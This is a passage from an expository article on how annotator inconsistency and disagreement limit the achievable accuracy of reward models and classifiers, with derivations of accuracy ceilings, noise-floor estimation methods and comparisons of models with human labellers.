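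Newer models may be more consistent. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each annotated the same 50 research papers twice, and the model was more consistent than the people. The researchers warn that this doesn't make its annotations more accurate, because a model can repeat the same bias every time. Agreement between different AI judges was above 90% in *TaP*, but this doesn't show that they were accurate either, because the models may share biases.

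*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with people on 14 published annotation tasks. On the seven tasks where people agreed with each other least, the alpha between people averaged 0.28, while the alpha between a model and people was between 0.29 and 0.44 for nearly all the models. A steady annotator can match people more often than people match each other, as with the predictor in the wavering pool. But the models also agreed with people less on these tasks than on the other seven.

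### Consistent but wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured consistency and reliability separately. Nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and two small AI judges scored each response three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

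Both judges gave almost identical scores when repeated, but those scores disagreed badly with people's. Subtracting 23 points from all of LLaMA's scores would correct the average but leave the correlation at 0.275, so LLaMA would still rank many responses differently from people. The responses came from a small version of GPT-2, a very old model, and the human scorers agreed with each other unusually well (average correlation 0.967). Stronger judges might agree with people much more, but measuring only their consistency wouldn't show whether they do.

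To see why a noisy person can still be the better annotator, let v be the share of pairs on which an annotator's most frequent answer is the one the developers want, and η the chance that a single label departs from that answer. If η is the same for every pair, then

share of labels that are right = v × (1 − η) + (1 − v) × η

In a hypothetical comparison, a person's usual answer is right on 85% of pairs, but the person departs from it 20% of the time. The other annotator is an AI judge that never changes its answer and is right on 75% of pairs.

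| | Self-agreement | One label right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| AI judge | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The judge does better than the person when each gives one label per pair, but the person does better when they give three independent labels, which cost more. Running the judge three times doesn't change this, because it makes the same mistakes on every run.

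## How self-agreement limits the accuracy of a predictor

The person in this comparison repeats only 68% of their labels, but a predictor that always gave their usual answer would match 80% of them. Self-agreement is therefore not the accuracy ceiling, but it limits the range in which the ceiling can fall. Where it falls depends on whether the annotator is a little unsure about every pair or certain about some and guessing on the rest.

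### Deriving the ceiling

Take one annotator and one pair of responses, and let p again be the chance that the annotator picks response A. A prediction of A matches the next label with probability p, and a prediction of B matches it with probability 1 − p. The best prediction is whichever answer is more likely, so over many pairs

ceiling = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

where E means the average over pairs. If the annotator judges the same pair twice and the two answers are independent, both are A with probability p² and both are B with probability (1 − p)². Self-agreement is therefore

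C = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

For a single pair, the two quantities compare as follows.

| How often the annotator gives their usual answer | Self-agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Statisticians call the gap between the ceiling and 100% the Bayes error. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) define it as the lowest error any classifier can achieve. They add that it can help detect overfitting, where a model has in effect learned the test answers.

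Researchers rarely know p for each pair, but a repeat test gives them C. That is enough to put limits on the ceiling:

C ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2C − 1)) / 2

To prove the lower limit, write h for the larger of p and 1 − p on a given pair. Self-agreement on that pair is h² + (1 − h)². Since 1 − h is never larger than h,

h² + (1 − h)² ≤ h × h + (1 − h) × h = h

Averaging over pairs gives C ≤ ceiling. The two are equal only if h is 1 or ½ on every pair, meaning the annotator is either certain or guessing. The inequality also holds because an annotator's earlier label is itself a prediction of the later one, and it can't be more accurate than the best prediction.

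The upper limit starts from an identity that anyone can check by expanding both sides:

(2h − 1)² = 2 × (h² + (1 − h)²) − 1

Averaged over pairs, the right-hand side is 2C − 1. The average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average, because the difference between them is a variance. So

(2 × ceiling − 1)² ≤ 2C − 1

and taking the square root of both sides gives the upper limit. The ceiling reaches this limit only if h is the same for every pair.

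#### The nearest-neighbour connection

These limits are a version of a much older result about the nearest-neighbour rule, a simple classifier that gives each new item the label of the most similar stored example. In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, Cover and Hart (1967) studied how much worse this rule is than the best possible one.

With unlimited data, the nearest stored example is so similar to the new item that copying its label is like asking for a second label of the same item. The rule's error rate is then the flip rate, D. If R is the Bayes error, Cover and Hart's result is

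R ≤ D ≤ 2R(1 − R)

Replacing D with 1 − C and R with 1 − ceiling turns this into the limits above. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removed some technical conditions on the data with a short proof that also uses the variance argument. A repeat test doesn't need those conditions because the "neighbour" is the same pair of responses.

The inequality also gives a quick lower bound on the noise floor, which is at least half the flip rate because D is at most 2R. For a flip rate of 32%, this bound is 16%, while the full formula gives a tighter bound of 20%.

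### Limits from the chatbot repeat test

In the three-day test of chatbot preferences, self-agreement (C) was 68.0%. The upper limit is then (1 + √(2C − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80%, before allowing for the small sample. Three different sets of pairs would all produce the same 68%.

| Set of pairs | Self-agreement | Ceiling |
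|---|---|---|
| The annotator gives their usual answer 80% of the time on every pair | 68% | 80% |
| 90% of the time on half the pairs, about 64% on the other half | 68% | 77% |
| The annotator is certain about 36% of pairs and guesses on 64% | 68% | 68% |

Real pairs are unlikely to be equally difficult. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with lotteries, the flip rate was about 1% on some questions and 30% on others. The ceiling for a typical set of chatbot responses is therefore probably below the top of the range, but self-agreement alone isn't enough to determine how far below.

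For participants who first answered "much better", self-agreement was 73.9%. The same formula gives an accuracy ceiling between 73.9% and 84.6%. This range applies to predicting a new label on those pairs, which might express a strong preference, a slight one or none. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead tested its model on the original strong labels, which could be more reliable.

Suppose that on one pair, an annotator answers "A much better" 50% of the time, "A slightly better" 20% and "B slightly better" 30%. After a strong first answer, which always favours A, a repeat also favours A 70% of the time. From that 70%, the formula would give an upper limit of about 82% for accuracy on strong labels. But a predictor that always chose A would match every strong label on this pair. Calculating the limit for strong labels would require repeats in which both answers were strong.

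Ratings have a similar limit. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the fact that even a model that gave every item's true value would not correlate perfectly with people's average ratings, because those averages contain noise. If the averages of two independent panels correlate at r, this model's correlation with one panel's average is √r. A correlation of 0.36 between panels would therefore limit the model to a correlation of 0.6. The preference calculation has the same numbers because 2C − 1 is the correlation between two labels when the sides are random.

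### Why a fourth presentation helps and a third doesn't

Repeating each pair more times might show which of the three sets in the table is closest to the truth. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses an example about X-rays to explain what repeats can reveal. A model gives each scan in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or the model can't distinguish the half that clearly show such a bone from the half that clearly don't.

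A second doctor's label for each scan distinguishes the two cases, just as repeating a question distinguishes annotators who each waver from annotators who disagree with one another. Ahdritz and colleagues prove more generally that k independent labels per item reveal the first k moments of the underlying probabilities p, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to pᵏ.

If developers score a model's probabilities by squared error, two labels per comparison are enough to find the noise floor exactly. For example, if the model gives A a 70% chance, its squared error is 0.09 when the annotator picks A and 0.49 when the annotator picks B. The lowest possible average is E[p(1 − p)], where p is the annotator's probability of picking A. This is half the flip rate, or 0.16 when self-agreement is 68%. All three sets in the table have this floor, even though their accuracy ceilings differ.

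A third label doesn't help to locate the accuracy ceiling. The chance that three answers all match is

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p)

The flip rate is the average of 2p(1 − p), so it already determines how often three answers match. If self-agreement is 68%, an annotator gives the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs, whichever set the pairs came from. A third presentation still makes the estimate of C more precise, because it provides three comparisons per pair instead of one. This argument assumes that the developers decide at random which response to call A. If A always meant the longer response, for example, the direction of the answers could narrow the range.

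With four presentations, the answers can split two against two. The chance of this is 6p²(1 − p)², which the flip rate doesn't determine.

| Set of pairs with 68% self-agreement | All four match | Three against one | Two against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer 80% of the time on every pair | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Certain about 36%, guessing on 64% | 44% | 32% | 24% |

If 20% of pairs split evenly, the ceiling must be between about 71% and 77%, half the width of the original range. However, estimating that share precisely takes many pairs. With 75 pairs, the margin of error on the 20% would be about 9 points, as large as the difference between the two sets. Annotators would also have more chances to remember their earlier answers.

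### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the repeated answers are independent, that there are only two possible answers, and that p stays the same between presentations. When one of these assumptions fails, the result is usually off in a predictable direction.

| Problem | Measured self-agreement | Calculated limits on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators remember earlier answers | Too high | Too high |
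| Annotators alternate on purpose | Too low | Too low |
| Standards change between sessions | Too low | Too low for labels from one session |
| Researchers count ties as changes | Too low | Too low for forced choices |

Memory can greatly inflate self-agreement. If participants in the chatbot test had remembered and repeated 30% of their answers, self-agreement on the rest would have been only about 54%. The ceiling on a predictor's accuracy would then be between 54% and 65% rather than between 68% and 80%.

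A change in standards has the opposite effect. In an extreme case, annotators might be certain about every pair in both sessions but permanently change their minds about 32% of them in between. Self-agreement would be 68%, although a predictor could match every label from either session alone. A predictor trained on the first session and tested on the second would match only 68%, because its training data wouldn't include the change. Whether developers should count drift as noise therefore depends on how long they expect to use the predictor.

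If an annotator's answers are independent with a fixed p, average self-agreement C can't be below 50%, except by chance in a small sample. When C is lower, 2C − 1 is negative and has no real square root, so the formula fails. This happens for the annotator who repeated only 20.0% of their hate speech labels.

Ties are harder to correct for, because nobody knows what the participants would have chosen without them. The earlier estimate was that 13 or 14 of the 24 changes in the chatbot test could have been switches from one side to "about the same". If those participants had been forced to pick a side and had guessed, about half would have repeated their first answer. Self-agreement would then have been about 77%, and the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy would have been between 77% and 87%.

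When the predictor also has to predict ties, there are three possible answers, and self-agreement has to count exact matches among all three. Self-agreement is still a lower limit on the highest accuracy a predictor can reach. The upper limit on that accuracy is a little higher than with two possible answers, because the annotator's less common answers can be divided between two alternatives. For 68% self-agreement, the upper limit is about 81%.

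Even if every assumption holds, the limits apply only to pairs like the ones the annotators repeated.

### Pooled and personalised ceilings

The analysis so far assumes that the predictor can learn one annotator's habits. A reward model without annotator identity as an input can learn only q, the average of p across annotators, so its accuracy is at most E[max(q, 1 − q)].

The earlier formula for disagreement between people, halved and averaged over pairs, becomes

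E[q(1 − q)] = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Here Var(p) is the variance of p between people on the same pair, averaged over pairs. Suppose that on one pair, one annotator picks A 90% of the time and another picks B 90% of the time. For both of them, p(1 − p) is 0.09. The average of their p values, q, is 0.5, so q(1 − q) is 0.25. The remaining 0.16 is the variance of p between them.

Suppose two annotators have opposite preferences between a pair of responses, and each chooses their preferred response 90% of the time. A personalised model that knows which annotator is answering can match 90% of their labels. A pooled model must make the same prediction for both, so it can match only 50%. Each annotator's self-agreement is 82%, so a developer who compared the pooled model's accuracy with that figure would wrongly conclude that the model had a lot of room to improve.

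The proof for one annotator also works for a pool of annotators, where replacing self-agreement with between-annotator agreement gives limits on the pooled ceiling. The table shows the results of both calculations for the earlier repeat studies of text classification that had two possible labels.

| Task | Ceiling for a pooled model | Ceiling for a personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 64.2% to 76.6% | 74.5% to 85.0% |
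| Offensive language | 68.3% to 80.2% | 74.4% to 84.9% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% to 86.2% | 80.5% to 89.1% |

The personalised ceiling can't be lower than the pooled one, because a personalised model can always make the same prediction for every annotator. But the ranges for the two ceilings overlap, so we can't tell from these studies how much accuracy knowing the annotator would add. For hate speech, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

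Researchers have often treated between-annotator agreement as the ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that this agreement approximates the upper limit for a classifier. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to argue against this view in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. The limits above support them for two-option labels, because between-annotator agreement is the lowest value the pooled ceiling can take.

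A model can also exceed the agreement between experts because its test labels come from fewer people. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found that experts agreed on 82% to 88% of recordings. The models exceeded that level on a collection called TUAB, partly, the researchers suggest, because one team had labelled all of it. A model can learn that team's habits, including any that other experts would dispute. Its score is then closer to a personalised ceiling than to a pooled one, and it may overstate how well the model would match experts at a different hospital.

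Several systems try to learn individual standards. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) investigates models that predict each annotator's label separately, because majority voting can hide systematic disagreements about subjects such as hate speech. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reports that models with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator predicted aggregate labels at least as well as models trained on majority votes. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), developers choose the mix of people whose predicted votes decide the answer. A single decision still can't satisfy people who disagree, so the pooled ceiling remains, but this approach makes the choice of whom to satisfy explicit.

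### Changing the scoring target

Some of a model's apparent errors come from labels that depart from the annotator's own usual answer. If this happens with the same probability, η, on every pair, then

observed accuracy = η + (1 − 2η) × agreement with the usual answer

Suppose η is 20% and the model matches 74% of new labels. Rearranging the formula gives

(0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.90

The model therefore agrees with the annotator's usual answer on 90% of pairs. Noise also makes models look more alike. A second model that matched 71% of labels would agree with the usual answer on 85% of pairs, so the 3-point gap in test scores reflects a 5-point gap in agreement with the annotator's usual answer.

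This correction can be badly wrong if η varies between pairs. If an annotator is certain about 36% of pairs and favours one response by only 51 to 49 on the rest, self-agreement is again 68%, and a developer might conclude that η is 20% everywhere.

| Model | Matches a new label | Agrees with the usual answer | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the certain pairs, guesses on the rest | 68.0% | 68% | 80% |
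| Gives the usual answer on every pair | 68.6% | 100% | 81% |

The correction gives nearly the same result for both models, although one predicts the annotator's usual answer on every pair and the other doesn't. It also overstates the accuracy of the model that guesses, because all of that model's mistakes are on pairs where the annotator is unsure. Reward models probably make more of their mistakes on close pairs too, so the correction probably overstates their accuracy as well. However, an annotator who picks one response 51 times out of 100 barely has a usual answer, and predicting it wrongly does little harm.

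In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call an annotator's usual answer the "primary label". They estimate how often labels differ from it, using repeated questions where a dataset has them, and then compare a classifier's predictions with the estimated primary labels of all the annotators. In a task that involved judging whether online comments were toxic, classifiers had scored up to 0.95 on ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones (0.5 is chance). Even a classifier that perfectly predicted the annotators' combined label for every comment scored only 0.73 against the estimated primary labels.

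The adjustment removes each annotator's inconsistency with themselves but keeps the disagreement between annotators. In the example of two annotators with opposite tastes, it would help a personalised model but not a model trained on their pooled labels.

| Model | Ceiling against a new label | Ceiling against usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50% | 50% |
| Personalised | 90% | 100% |

Combining several people's labels into a majority label changes the accuracy ceiling again, which comparisons between models and people often overlook. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge labeled 168 images. The judge matched the majority label 67.9% of the time, while pairs of people matched each other 57.6% of the time. The judge's higher figure is not clear evidence that it labels better than a person, because a majority label is easier to match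 than one person's label.

The judge's weighted kappa averaged about 0.56 against each person separately, while the people averaged 0.53 against each other. The judge scored 0.73 against the majority, so most of its apparent advantage comes from comparing it with the majority rather than with individuals.

For the same reason, a predictor's accuracy can exceed the share of people who side with the majority. *TASTE* (2026) collected designers' preferences about AI-generated graphics, with five people judging each pair. On average, 74.1% of them sided with the majority, and the researchers treat this figure as a natural ceiling for a model that predicts the majority. A second calculation, which assumes that a model can only guess when the vote is nearly even, gives a ceiling of 76.7%. The researchers consider any accuracy above 78% suspicious.

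Both figures are close to what we would expect if every designer had a 69% chance of picking the more popular design in each pair. A predictor that always picked the more popular design would then match the majority of five designers about 82% of the time. It would legitimately exceed 78%, partly because it would do better than chance on the nearly even votes.

Restricting a test to pairs with a clear majority can make people look more consistent than they are. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) applied this restriction to recordings of synthetic speech. On one set from commercial systems, 76.4% of listeners sided with the majority on the pairs that had a clear one. But when the researchers randomly split each pair's 15 listeners into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. Some pairs get lopsided votes by luck, and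 selecting those pairs makes listeners appear to share a preference that a new group might not show.

### Models that are more reliable than their labellers

In the example with 74% observed accuracy, the model agrees with the annotator's usual answer on 90% of pairs, while a new label from the annotator agrees with that answer on only 80%. The model can be a better guide to the annotator's usual preferences than one more label because it learns from many labels, and errors in different directions partly cancel.

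*Rule Writing or Annotation*, which compares ways to build software that finds noun phrases, treats each annotator's score against a reference standard as an upper limit for any system trained on that annotator's labels. The systems in that study did score close to their annotators, but this could happen if most of the annotators' errors were consistent misunderstandings, which a system would learn too. Random errors don't impose the same limit.

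*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a way to test whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody knows the right answers. It also mentions an early example from Goldberg (1970), in which a model trained only to imitate experts' judgements made better predictions than the experts.

Their test has two parts. The first puts an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy. If two annotators are both right, they must agree, so agreement is at least as common as both being right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is no less likely to be right when another annotator is right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their individual accuracies, which leads to

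average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The average counts each annotator's agreement with themselves as 100%. Xu and colleagues also use a version that leaves out this self-agreement. That version gives a lower limit but is only approximate when there are few annotators.

This limit and the ceiling formula both use a square root, but this limit is looser. When agreement is 68%, it is about 82.5%, while the formula for two options gives 80%. It is looser because the proof ignores cases where two annotators agree on the wrong option, which can happen often when there are only two.

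The second part puts a lower limit on the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues assume that when the annotators' combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. The model's agreement with the combined labels then can't exceed its true accuracy. If this agreement is higher than the upper limit on the annotators' accuracy, the model must be more accurate than they are on average.

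They applied the test to published results on three language tasks. The table shows the strongest model they considered for each task and the approximate limit for annotators.

| Task | Upper limit for annotators | Model's agreement with combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences, 3 labels | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Sentiment, 2 labels | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, 5 labels | 66.0% | 59.1% |

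For sentence inference, with 10,000 test items, the calculated confidence that the model was more accurate than the average annotator was over 99.9%. For two-label sentiment, the gap was almost as large, but the test set was much smaller and the confidence was at most 62%. The five-label result doesn't show that the model was worse than people, because an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy can be well above their real accuracy.

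Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour or shape in 100 pictures per task. Workers were more likely to be right when another worker was right, by 1.4 percentage points for colours and 4.4 for shapes. When the workers' combined answer was wrong, the models were right between 58% and 100% of the time. But these models had learned from computer-generated pictures, apparently with the correct answers, so they could not have copied the workers' mistakes.

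A reward model learns directly from people's labels, so the second assumption is much less safe. With two options, that assumption requires the model to be right on at least half of the pairs where the majority is wrong. Suppose the majority is wrong on 15% of pairs because annotators favour longer responses, and the reward model learns to favour length on those same pairs. Its agreement with the majority could be 100% while its true accuracy was 85%. The model would then pass the test as better than its annotators, even if some of them didn't share the bias and were right more often than it was.

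## Estimating the ceiling and comparing reward models with it

Self-agreement and between-annotator agreement are each compatible with a wide range of accuracy ceilings. Researchers who have several labels for each item can try to estimate the noise floor directly. This can work well with 50 labels per item, but the preference datasets described below have five or fewer. With so few labels, whether a model appears to have any room to improve can depend on the estimation method.

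### Counting minority votes

Ishida and colleagues estimate the noise floor without training a model. For each item, they take the share of annotators, s, who chose the first of two labels, and then average the smaller side of the vote over all items:

estimated floor = average of min(s, 1 − s)

If 40 of 50 people prefer response A, the pair contributes 0.2 to the error estimate, because a predictor that answers "A" will get a fifth of the labels wrong. The method needs only the vote counts, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' diagnoses without sharing patients' records.

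With few votes, the estimated floor is too low. If people are evenly split on a pair, the true floor is 50%, but three votes can only divide 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, so the smaller side is never more than a third.

| Labels per pair | Average estimate if 80% of people favour one response | Average estimate if people are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 16% | 25% |
| 5 | 19% | 31% |
| 50 | 20% | 44% |
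| True floor | 20% | 50% |

With two or three labels per pair, the estimate of the floor averages exactly half the rate at which two labels disagree, which is only a lower bound on the true floor. If annotators agree 72% of the time, the method puts the ceiling at 86%, but by the formula from the previous section, the ceiling is at most 83%.

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the estimate is never too high on average, and that its error shrinks faster for clear items than for close ones as labels accumulate. The paper tests this on 10,000 small photographs, divided into animals and other things, with about 50 labels each. The earlier formula allowed an error of up to 0.557, which is uninformative because the lowest achievable error rate with two classes can't exceed 0.5. The new formula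 reduces that limit to 0.00276.

That improvement relies on an image classifier with an error rate of 0.05%, which shows that almost all the photographs are easy. Reward models are not accurate enough to show the same about preference pairs. For a model with a 28% error rate and three labels per pair, the new formula allows an error of 72 percentage points.

Ishida and colleagues also describe an unbiased estimate for cases where researchers know which label is more likely for each item. This estimate is the average share of votes for the other label. Developers don't usually know the likelier label, but they could use some of the votes to pick it and the rest to measure how often annotators vote against it. They would sometimes pick the wrong label, so this estimate is too high on average. In the 80% example, where the true floor is 20%, using three votes to pick the label and one to check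 it gives an average of 26%, compared with 16% from the minority share of three votes.

#### A floor for the wrong labels

The photographs also show why the labels used to estimate the floor must be collected in the same way as the test labels. Ishida and colleagues found that the classifier's error was below their estimated floor, which should be impossible. The dataset's creators had searched for images of a named object, shrunk them, and asked people to remove the mistakes. The 50 annotators saw only the shrunken image and had to work out what it was, so they were less certain.

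When the researchers scored the classifier against labels from those annotators, its error was at or slightly above the floor. A developer could run into the same problem by estimating a floor from hurried crowd workers and then testing a reward model on labels from careful experts.

### Using a model's own confidence

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a developer can't count minority labels and might instead use the probabilities that a reward model predicts. These probabilities are calibrated if, among all the pairs where the model gives response A a 70% chance, annotators choose A 70% of the time.

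Ushio and colleagues show that calibration isn't enough to estimate the error floor accurately. In their example, items come from two equally common groups that a classifier could separate perfectly, so the true floor is zero. A model that gives every item a 50% chance of being in either group is perfectly calibrated, but it yields an estimate of 50%.

A calibrated reward model's own confidence can't show whether the model has reached its ceiling. If the model is 70% confident about every pair, it is wrong on 30% of them, and the error floor estimated from its confidence is also 30%. The two figures match for any calibrated model, however good or bad, so a developer who compared them would always conclude that the model couldn't improve.

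Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts the items by predicted probability and replaces the predictions with the never-decreasing sequence that best fits the actual labels. With enough data, this gives the right error floor if the original predictions rank the items correctly, even if the probabilities themselves are wrong. But a reward model that put all the pairs in the correct order would already be as accurate as possible after a simple adjustment to its cutoff, so the method is more useful when the probabilities come from somewhere else, such as annotators' own confidence ratings.

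The researchers compared calibration methods by adding known amounts of noise to the labels and checking whether the estimated floor rose as it should. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were each among the best methods on most of the six datasets.

Ishida and colleagues had earlier used Platt scaling to estimate an error floor for predicting acceptance decisions at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They converted each paper's average review score into a probability of acceptance and obtained floors from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. These figures measure how well the average score predicts the decision, but don't account for the chance that other reviewers, or the same reviewers on another day, would have given different scores.

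### One classifier, several floors

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tested how much the estimation method matters when labels are scarce. The main dataset, GoEmotions, averages 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, a public classifier was wrong on 38.8% of labels. Inoshita then estimated the share of those errors that no model could have avoided.

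| Method | Unavoidable share of the errors |
|---|---|
| Vote shares, after removing estimated annotator mistakes | about 38% |
| Vote shares as they stand | about 52% |
| Methods that correct for having few votes | 90% to 103% |

The last row combines two methods, with and without removing annotator mistakes. One method estimates from the whole dataset how common unanimous and divided texts are, and uses this to interpret each text's three or so votes. The true share cannot exceed 100%, so Inoshita treats a calculated share above that as a warning that the floor is too high or that test labels have leaked.

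To avoid using the same votes twice, Inoshita estimated the floor from half of each text's annotators and scored the classifier against the other half. This makes the comparison fairer, but leaves only one or two labels in each half for most texts. The only claim that held up under every check was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable, and the true share could be much higher.

Removing annotators' mistakes also changes what the floor refers to. A classifier scored on predicting a fresh label from a random annotator has to predict careless answers too, which no model can do. The 38% is therefore probably too low for that scoring target, which is acceptable for a cautious lower bound but not for a best guess.

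Tasks with two labels are more like preference data. In collections with about five annotators per text, the unavoidable share ranged from 41% to 64% for offensive language and from 36% to 67% for irony.

Inoshita also applied both direct methods to GoEmotions, treating each emotion as a yes-or-no question. Ishida and colleagues' method and a simplified version of isotonic calibration each gave a floor of 2.7%. A method that corrects for having few votes gave 3.7%, and another gave 11.2%. All four floors are low because most emotions are absent from most texts, but the highest is about four times the lowest.

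Ishida and colleagues' 50 votes per photograph came from different people, and so did Inoshita's votes. Their floors combine each person's inconsistency with stable differences between people, so they apply only to a pooled model. To estimate the floor for a personalised model, researchers would have to count repeated votes from each person separately.

### Agreement as a supposed upper limit

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* treats agreement between annotators as an approximate ceiling on classifier performance and compares the two on six datasets. Classifiers came close to annotator agreement on three datasets and stayed below it on the other three. These results are consistent with agreement being a ceiling, but they could also have occurred because the classifiers were worse than the best possible one.

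Richie and colleagues used simulations to show what a better classifier could do. In the first, two artificial annotators labelled 100 test items. Each item had a single numerical feature, and a higher value made a positive label more likely. They trained a simple model on 1,000 other items, half labelled by each annotator.

| | Two annotators | Model and annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | about 0.35 |
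| F1, a combined measure of missed and false positives | 0.58 | 0.67 |

About half the labels were positive, so a kappa of 0.16 corresponds to raw agreement of about 58%. The limits from the previous section then put the ceiling between 58% and 70%. The model's kappa corresponds to an accuracy of about 67.5%, well above the agreement rate and close to the upper limit.

Because both annotators followed the same rule, the simulation could equally represent one person labelling the test items twice, as Richie and colleagues point out.

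They then varied how noisy the annotators were, how much their standards differed, and how much relevant information the model lacked. A model that always gave its most likely answer beat the annotators' agreement in 26 of 27 combinations. The exception combined a model that lacked a lot of information with very consistent annotators who shared the same standard. Older language models lacked much of the relevant information, which may explain why agreement once looked like a ceiling.

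Agreement and model performance were also correlated across the first set of simulations, at 0.48. Low agreement is therefore a reason to expect low accuracy, even though it doesn't set the limit.

The mistake can lead to wasted effort. Richie and colleagues describe researchers who built a new dataset of word similarities partly because models had reached human agreement on the existing ones. If agreement wasn't the ceiling, the old datasets could still have helped tell better models from worse ones.

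### Agreement in preference datasets

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives early figures for agreement on preference labels. Labelers chose between two summaries of the same text and agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs with enough shared labels, a single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers matched it 77%.

Apart from sampling error, the ceiling for matching a researcher's choice must be at least 77%, because the majority vote already matches it that often. If researchers answer much as labelers do, the 72% agreement also limits the ceiling to at most 83%.

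The gain from 72% to 77% also helps estimate the ceiling. If people were unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them would agree 72% of the time, but taking a majority of three wouldn't raise agreement. If every pair were equally hard, the majority would match a researcher 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to this second case, and together with the 72% it implies a ceiling of about 80% to 82%. But a small sampling error would change this estimate considerably. If the true figure for the majority were 74%, the ceiling would be between 74% and 80%.

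More recent datasets report agreement as a weighted kappa, which can't be converted into raw agreement. The figures below come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | How people answered | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Chose a response or called a tie | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Scored each response from 1 to 5 | 0.389 |
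| HelpSteer2-Preference | Chose a response, with no tie option | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | As above | 0.878 |

Zhang and colleagues also counted pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The pairs they counted made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Such percentages overstate how often two annotators disagree, because each extra annotator adds another chance of disagreement. If four people each had a 90% chance of choosing the more popular response, at least one would dissent on 34% of pairs, although any two would agree on 82%.

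The researchers read samples of these pairs and looked for reasons annotators might disagree. The most common was verbosity, which they found in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Errors in a response accounted for only 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than noise.

The evidence doesn't establish that people disagree because of stable differences in taste, since nobody answered the same question twice. A difference in length between two responses could lead people with different tastes to disagree, but it could also lead the same person to answer differently the second time. In the earlier studies of text classification, such inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement between people.

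#### How filtering raises agreement

The rise in annotator agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 in HelpSteer2-Preference comes from discarding labels, not from better annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers and averaged them. They dropped a pair if those three answers were more than two points apart or if the average rounded to zero.

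Suppose five people answer −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The three most similar answers are 1, 2 and 2, so the pair goes into the dataset as a clear win for the second response. Two of the five people preferred the first response, but the filtered data doesn't show this. A reward model tested on filtered labels therefore has a lower noise floor than one tested on a new answer from one of the same people.

### Reward models beside people

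A comparison between a model and people should score both against the same kind of label. The table includes a panel and a group of AI annotators as well as reward models.

| Data | Label to match | One person | Model or panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | A researcher's choice | 72% | 77%, majority of three labelers |
| Chatbot training data, 2024 | A domain expert's judgement | about 70% | about 64%, AI annotators |
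| Answers using stored memories, 2026 | A participant's "much better" answer | 73.9%, same person three days later | 72.8%, reward model |
| RewardBench, 2024 | The benchmark's preset answer | | 94.1%, reward model |

The second row comes from *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024). Its human annotators were closer to the experts than a group of cooperating AI annotators was, though newer AI systems might do better.

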